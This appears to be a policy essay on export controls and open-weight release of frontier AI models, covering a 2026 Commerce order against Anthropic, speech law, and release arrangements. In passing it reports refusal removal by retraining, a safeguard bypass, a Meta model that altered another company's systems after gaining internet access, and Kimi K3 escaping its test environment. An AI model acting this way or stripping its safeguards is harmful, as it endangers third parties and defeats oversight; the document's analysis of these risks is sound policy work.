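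The Biden administration applied its first export control on model weights to closed models. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mainly with chips but also created classification 4E091 for model weights. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations required a licence for any destination, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

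The AI Diffusion Rule barred sending frontier weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. Elsewhere abroad, only companies based in the United States or its closest allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical protection, staff and suppliers, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule did not require the same security for weights stored in the United States.

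The US AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models entirely. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training compute exceeded the rule's threshold. Oddly, this meant a Chinese company could lift the controls on less powerful American models by publishing the weights of a better one. The European code contains a similar exemption.

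The open-weight exemption has at least two explanations, one practical and one political. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points to the intense opposition from supporters of open models to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered those models, before the governor vetoed it.

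The exemption left only a narrow class of models under control, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes, but that class consisted of the most capable closed models, the ones a spy would have most reason to steal.

The rule was barely tested, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it and Commerce adopted a policy of not enforcing it. In June 2026 Reddie wrote that BIS was still not enforcing 4E091. By then Commerce had found another way to apply export controls to a model.

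### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A researcher at Amazon then found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China. The letters take effect at once, so Commerce can act quickly, but they are private, so other companies have to guess what worried it.

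The letter to Anthropic was far broader than such letters usually are. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. This included foreign staff at Anthropic's own offices in the United States. The same requirement applied to a customer in Toronto, a German engineer in San Francisco and a customer in Beijing.

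Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Another developer could prepare for such an order by verifying its users' nationality in advance, much as a bank checks its customers' identity. For Anthropic, by its own count, this would have meant checking hundreds of millions of people.

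Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had described, only verbally, a bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the bypass had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Commerce did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was.

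The order ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Four days later Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for later models. Fable returned to the public on 1 July with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

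### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

Commerce's side of the argument starts from the "deemed export" doctrine, under which a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it. The same reasoning might apply to a powerful model if access to it is like access to technical knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and the White House, says that the Biden administration generally spared emerging technologies from deemed-export rules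 because of the effect on American business.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item may reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could worry officials under the second power, but they call a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The risk that a model might reach Chinese intelligence does not obviously explain why a hospital in Canada needs a licence.

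They also point out that the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item. On a narrower reading of the order, officials were worried about particular outputs, such as working attack code. Commerce might have a stronger case for regulating those outputs, because the user does receive them.

A court may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within three weeks, so the judge may have little left to decide.

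The theory behind the order fits open weights better than hosted access, because someone who downloads the weights has the model itself. But the regulations exclude published information, so they don't restrict the download. Commerce therefore claimed power over a model whose developer could monitor users and cut them off, even though the same regulations would let another company publish the weights of an equally capable model.

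Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know whether their models met those thresholds, but the classification would not restrict published models unless Commerce also amended the exclusion that covers them.

### The encryption cases

The US government has tried before to use export controls against people who wanted to publish computer code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining the method. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he would have needed an arms export licence to publish it.

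Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, 2–1. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which forces people to get permission before they speak. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, no firm deadline, and no duty to defend a refusal promptly in court.

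The Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, is not binding. The court withdrew it later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on published encryption code, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, brought the other main case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

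Junger's victory was narrow. Because code also makes computers do things, the court applied a test that is fairly lenient toward the government. Under that test, the government may restrict expression if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed, because the rules had just changed. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied a similar test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It held that the program was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it.

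### Would a court treat weights as speech?

No one knows yet whether a government can restrict open release. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) calls the question unclear and argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The argument against protecting weights as speech is that they are much further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and the *Bernstein* panel relied on that. The panel did not decide whether the machine-readable version of a program was protected. Training produces weights automatically, and nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading them.

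Publishing a model's weights may count as speech. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing weights is one way for a lab to share its results with other scientists. A table of measurements can be speech even if a machine recorded every number in it. A developer also chooses the training material and the behaviour it rewards, so a model may express some of those choices.

If a court treated weights as speech, it would probably still consider what people can do with them, as courts did with encryption and DVD software. The government would then have to show that its rule would reduce the harm. It could make a good case for blocking the release of the first model able to design a new pathogen, but a much weaker one for blocking an American model when an equally dangerous Chinese one was free to download.

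The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that a licensing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had short deadlines, clear criteria and quick access to a judge. The American AI Security Act would provide some of this protection by letting a developer go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. Lutnick's letter contained nothing comparable.

Research papers would be harder to restrict than weights, since they are plainly speech. In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

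### What a ban could reach

Even a law that survived in court would have little effect on files people already had. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, people shared the weights over peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator that a court could order to stop. Size is not much of an obstacle either, since a 1.4-terabyte copy of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

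In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at "chokepoints", where a rule can still affect what people do.

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* for a ban on models that have failed a safety test. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or use a model on servers run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all these companies. He compares the ban to laws on guns and child sexual abuse images, which remain worthwhile even though some criminals break them. He expects the ban to push dangerous models into the hidden markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

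MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models. Running Kimi K3 requires at least 18 expensive chips, so a small criminal gang would probably have to rent them, and the cloud company might notice what the gang was running. The argument is much weaker for a model that fits on a personal computer. Neither kind of control would hinder a hostile state with its own data centres, or a customer of a foreign cloud company. MacCarthy recognises this problem and proposes cooperation with China on a few clear, shared dangers.

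Just Security's 2025 article on open-source models points out that controls aimed only at foreigners would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access as people now understand it. Foreign buyers could still use intermediaries, as they have with chips, and the checks would not prevent misuse by Americans. The article proposes judging each model by its risks instead. Most would stay open to everyone, while developers might limit models that could help design biological weapons to vetted researchers.

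Restrictions can also send customers elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Anthropic order and promoted it as a model without borders. Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. At a G7 lunch that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight.

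This is decent evidence that the order gave rivals a selling point, but it doesn't show how many customers left. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The Chinese models' share rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth began long before the June order, and low prices may explain much of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser blame earlier chip controls for encouraging China to build cheap, open alternatives, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese labs would have advanced with unlimited American chips.

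### The exemption from federal review

In August 2026 the administration excluded open-weight models from the voluntary pre-release review that followed Trump's June order. Reports differ on whose models were exempt. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that officials had told leading American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the review would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the exemption applied to open models made by US companies. MacCarthy understood it to cover both American and Chinese models.

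These reports are compatible if officials exempted every open-weight model, which also fits what CNN's sources said. Outsiders can't check this because the framework is unpublished. The exemption matters more in practice to American developers, since Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer a model for the NSA to examine.

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new group that defended open models. The campaign was aimed at proposed restrictions on Chinese models, but he thinks it "overshot its mark". He agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but considers testing them a separate matter.

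One argument for the exemption is that testing would be futile, because users can strip out an open model's refusals after release, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. (The example shows that the model would answer, though not whether its answer was any good.)

Supporters of the exemption could add that the most capable open models usually trail closed ones, so officials will often have seen similar abilities already. Officials can also test an open model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If Chinese developers stay out of the review, it would delay the American companies that are supposed to compete with them.

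MacCarthy answers the first argument by noting that users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, though a company that hosts its model can block some attempts. A better reply is that the government could test an open model without its safeguards. Officials could then learn before release whether the unprotected model can do serious harm. If it can't, it doesn't matter how easily people remove its refusals.

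MacCarthy's stronger example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model. During cybersecurity testing, a contractor's configuration error gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after putting the model on sale, and plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the successor from the tests a closed model would face just because Meta plans to release its weights. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

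The exemption could also encourage a company that found the review slow or intrusive to avoid it by publishing its weights, which nobody can recall. This incentive is small while the review is voluntary, but would be much larger under a mandatory scheme with the same exemption. MacCarthy also thinks the government has given up leverage, because it could have made passing a safety review a condition of selling any model, American or Chinese, in the United States.

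### Measures against Chinese open models

Several people in Washington have proposed going further than a review. In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI models and exports of American ones to China, open models included. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In early September Lawfare reported that he still considered sanctions "on the table". It also described the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

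None of this amounted to a ban on open-weight models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

Sanctions on Moonshot could forbid American firms from paying it or signing contracts with it. They would have less effect on someone who had already downloaded its weights and owed it nothing. The law behind most US sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that weights are informational materials too. Americans have some constitutional right to receive foreign publications, so a ban could face a First Amendment challenge even though Moonshot is in Beijing.

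Making hosts liable would probably have more effect, because cloud companies have a lot to lose and would quickly stop offering the Chinese models. It would also hurt the American start-ups that build on those models. The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether it also covered models derived from Chinese ones. A company can retrain a Qwen model, rename it and publish it from California, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the result still counted as Chinese.

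Unlike Washington, the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes. In July, China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, possibly including limits on sending weights and training data abroad. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that open models have suited Beijing so far, but that it may now need to limit them.

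By October Beijing had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that the government wants the ability to cut off the supply but does not intend to use it now. If it did, copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain in circulation, and the controls would affect only later models.

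## Can security and openness be combined?

A government that wants both secure labs and open models has to decide which models developers may publish, and when. Several arrangements are meant to serve both aims, and a hypothetical model makes them easier to compare. Suppose an American lab finishes a model called Osprey and starts selling hosted access to it on 1 March 2027. Osprey can break into an ordinary company's network and take it over without human help, which no open-weight model in this example can do. In other respects it is about as good as the best closed models.

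### Waiting until the lead has gone

Under delayed release, a lab guards its model while the model is ahead of those openly available, then publishes the weights once anyone can download one that is equally capable. This protects the model during the months when theft would do the most harm, and the eventual release gives an adversary little that it couldn't already get. Meta's treatment of Muse Spark fits this pattern, though the company has not announced it as a policy.

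Osprey's release date would depend on what counts as an "equal" open model. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind the closed frontier on general benchmarks, so an equal one might appear in early June. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, which would mean waiting until September for an equal one. A lab that relied on general benchmarks could therefore release the world's best open hacking model three months before any other open model matched it. Comparing models on their most dangerous capability would be safer.

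Delaying the release of a model's weights also gives defenders time. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, favors releasing models in stages. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes giving selected users access first, then offering the public a monitored service, and then possibly releasing the weights. The company compares early access for defenders to the private warning that security researchers give a software maker before they publish a flaw.

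Suppose Osprey's early users find a serious flaw in software on 10 million machines, and every month the owners of half the remaining machines install the fix. After three months 1.25 million machines are still vulnerable, and after six months about 156,000. Delaying the open release for those six months does a lot of good, but the last machines probably belong to people who rarely update anything, so another six months might not help them much.

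The weakness of this arrangement is that other developers effectively set the release date. If Moonshot published a model equal to Osprey in April, the lab could release Osprey's weights that month too, even if defenders weren't ready. If foreign developers stopped publishing, Osprey's weights might never be released. A fixed date, such as a year after the first sale, would avoid that problem, but the lab would then release Osprey even if it was still far ahead. Thinking Machines would make each step toward release depend on how ready defenders are, but says it has not yet worked out how to measure readiness or what evidence should justify each step.

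Delaying release also doesn't prevent theft, so the lab still needs strong security while it waits. Publishing an old model can expose a newer one, because the two may share some of their design and someone could use the old weights to develop attacks that work on both.

### Publishing only what stays below a danger threshold

A lab can also base the decision on a model's abilities. It retrains the model as a hostile user might, and publishes it only if it stays below a danger threshold. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

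In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools.

They began by rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none, and it could still answer general science questions as well as before. Next they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text.

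The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was also worse than o3 at hacking.

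According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It had not retrained the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

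In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise the decision because it relied on a standard that keeps changing and an internal framework, without outside oversight. They add that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have since appeared, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The altered versions don't count against OpenAI's test, because OpenAI designed it on the assumption that people would remove the refusals. The lack of oversight is a better complaint, because outside experts commented on OpenAI's method but the company decided which of their recommendations to adopt. The model card lists those it adopted and those it did not.

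The "moving target" matters most for a model like Osprey. Under a fixed threshold, some abilities are too dangerous to publish regardless of what else is available. Under a relative standard, only the model's marginal risk compared with existing open models matters. Osprey would presumably fail both tests in March. In September, when an equal open model had appeared, it would still fail the fixed threshold but pass the relative standard, so the relative standard amounts to delayed release.

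Thinking Machines' testing of Inkling, the main 2026 successor to OpenAI's test, used the relative standard. Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI tested whether Inkling would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also retrained both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. It found nothing that would add material risk beyond existing open models. More outsiders took part than in OpenAI's test, but the retraining that Thinking Machines describes only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model in the dangerous skills. OpenAI's test is therefore better evidence of the worst that an attacker could do.

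A test before release can also go out of date. *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that people modify open models so quickly that a federal test could be obsolete within days and still give users false confidence. Hostile retraining partly addresses this, because testers build the most dangerous version they can before anyone else does. But they can't test for training methods invented after the weights are public, so a cautious lab would leave a wide margin below the threshold.

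*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes that government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set the thresholds and publish the testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. The institutes could also work with intelligence agencies to turn classified findings into guidance for developers. But the institutes have different priorities, and a model that fails a test in London can still be released in a country that doesn't require it. Letting leading labs help write the thresholds is also risky because, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out, it gives them some influence over when a competitor's model may reach the market.

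### Making the weights themselves safer

More models would pass such a test if their weights didn't contain the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the ability, and researchers found they could remove refusals from open models by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports on models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on tests of dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added to a finished model had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

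That is a large improvement, but an attack still takes little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the retraining needed 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would finish in about nine hours. The attacker in OpenAI's test could use thousands of times as much compute, though retraining a larger model would take more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, and a model with a web browser can search for it.

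Filtering had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company removed hazardous material from the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and found no clear difference in biology. The remaining half of the documents may have been enough to teach the same facts, in which case more thorough filtering would help. It might not help if general reasoning filled the gaps.

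Filtering the training data would probably do little for Osprey. Dangerous biology depends partly on particular findings and protocols that a model has to read in that data, as Thinking Machines argues. Hacking depends much more on understanding code, and a lab that removed that understanding would have a model programmers didn't want. The lab would also have had to decide to filter before training began, so by March it could do so only by starting again.

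*Beyond the Binary* lists several methods that might work later in the process. Some add layers that resist tampering, and one encrypts the parameters so that only authorised users can modify them. "Unlearning" is meant to erase a dangerous skill from a finished model. All are at an early stage, and further training may restore an erased skill. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for a harmless purpose. In July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned the company's research with AE Studio on modular training. Such methods are generally meant to confine a dangerous skill to one part of the network, which the developer can then leave out. If this worked for hacking, the lab could publish Osprey without that part and keep the whole model for vetted customers. The published version would still have to pass the hostile retraining test, and nobody has shown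 that a model this capable could.

### Access without the file

Defenders could start using Osprey on or before 1 March if the lab vetted them and kept the weights private. The simplest way to do this is through a hosted service with fewer restrictions for approved users. A hospital's security team could use Osprey to attack its own network and then fix the weaknesses it found.

Some defenders also need to change the model. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers retrain a model while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company has an interest in recommending retraining, but some defenders have needed it. For example, the winners of a competition run by the Pentagon's DARPA fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Retraining also lets a malicious customer get more out of a model than questions alone would, so the lab should apply stricter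 vetting to customers who retrain models.

For researchers who need to see inside a model, *Beyond the Binary* suggests "sandboxes", where they can experiment without receiving the raw weights. It also suggests letting credentialed researchers download some models, which is much riskier, even under rules like those for medical databases such as the UK Biobank. If 50 universities each had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their copy, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after a release of this kind. For a model like Osprey, a sandbox on the lab's own machines makes far more sense.

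In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) want the law to require large labs to release small "analog" models, each distilled from the lab's biggest closed model and trained in a similar way. Anyone could then inspect the small model's internals for general problems in how the lab trains. But a small copy of Osprey would be useful for studying how Osprey hacks only if it could hack too, and then it might itself exceed the danger threshold.

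Vetted access secures the weights better than any form of release, provided the lab's own security holds. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose who gets in. In July, Hugging Face couldn't get help from a closed model in the middle of an attack. AI Central reports an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations exclusive access to Mythos, could break American antitrust law. The published criteria and appeals that De Mooy wants for government reviews would also help with vetted access. The government can also intervene, as it did in June, when Anthropic's foreign customers were affected.

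The Centre for Future Generations combines these arrangements into a graded system. Most models would stay open. A model above the threshold that was still clearly useful to science would go to verified researchers or into a sandbox. The think tank accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Trading antitrust relief for open models

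None of this obliges a lab to publish anything. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an incentive for American labs in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. Labs could claim protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

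The labs want this protection because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Anthropic closes a network of fraudulent accounts that is distilling Claude, the same people can move to OpenAI the next day. It would help if the two companies could compare payment details and patterns of use. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let their researchers contact a rival directly about security. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight that is mainly about agreements to slow development, says existing laws only partly protect such cooperation. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on new guidelines this year but had not issued any when AI Central wrote about it.

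The public would get a steadier supply of American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, the newsletter that announced the plan, stresses that developers can't rely on one-off releases. The plan could also improve security. In 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so a company that switched from DeepSeek to gpt-oss might be safer and still use open weights.

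Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that the room for such releases is narrow. A model has to be better than the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, but not so good that releasing it would expose the lab's intellectual property. The minimum rises as the best Chinese open model improves, but the danger threshold doesn't. If a Chinese developer published an equal of Osprey, an American model that beat it at everything would be over the threshold, and one that stayed below would be worse at hacking and perhaps at ordinary programming too. The trade would then work only if the threshold were set relative to existing open models.

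A schedule also conflicts with an evaluation that can block a release. If a model failed a week before its release date, the lab would either miss the date, which the schedule is meant to prevent, or publish a weaker model. The lab and its waiting customers would both put pressure on the evaluator. A lab could also decline the deal if it thought antitrust relief was worth less than the sales it would lose to its own free model.

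Osprey itself might never be released this way, because the lab could meet its obligation with a smaller or older model and would probably prefer to.

| Arrangement | Could the lab publish Osprey's weights? | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Yes, once an equal open model exists | June by general ability, September by hacking ability | The lab, but competitors' releases set the date |
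| Fixed danger threshold | No | Only if somebody raises the threshold | The lab now; safety institutes under the Centre for Future Generations' plan |
| Safeguards in the weights | Only a version without the hacking skill | When a method survives hostile retraining | The lab, partly before training begins |
| Vetted access | No, but approved people can use the model | Use from 1 March or earlier | The lab, sometimes under government orders |
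| Antitrust trade | Perhaps, though another model would do | On a scheduled date, after an evaluation | The lab and an independent evaluator, under terms set by Congress |

### What countries without frontier labs would still lack

In every row of the table, a country with no frontier lab gets Osprey late, in a weaker form, or on somebody else's terms. Many such countries depend on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 government-backed efforts to build language models. Of the 40 whose approach is disclosed, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and another four combine that with training from scratch. So more than half of those 40 would lose at least part of their foundation if good open models stopped being released.

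Vetted access isn't a full substitute for open weights, because the supplier can end it. CNAS (2026) describes many countries as hedging against the risk that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. A lab could run Osprey in an allied country's data centre, which would keep that country's private records at home. But the lab could still switch the model off, and each new site would need the same protection against theft as the first. A lab can't switch off weights that a country has downloaded, but those weights become outdated as attackers get newer models.

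Until now, countries that want control of their own AI could turn to Chinese models if American labs kept theirs closed. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) examines what the draft export controls that Beijing announced that month mean for these countries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict the weights and source code of models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, or that rank in the world's top ten. China's commerce ministry gave the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure as one of its reasons, which is close to what worries American officials about Mythos.

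The draft leaves room for open models. It would not cover technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. How much room it leaves depends on how readily those licences are granted in practice. If Beijing did hold back its best models, American labs that followed the delayed-release rule would also publish later, because they would still be waiting for an equal model to appear.
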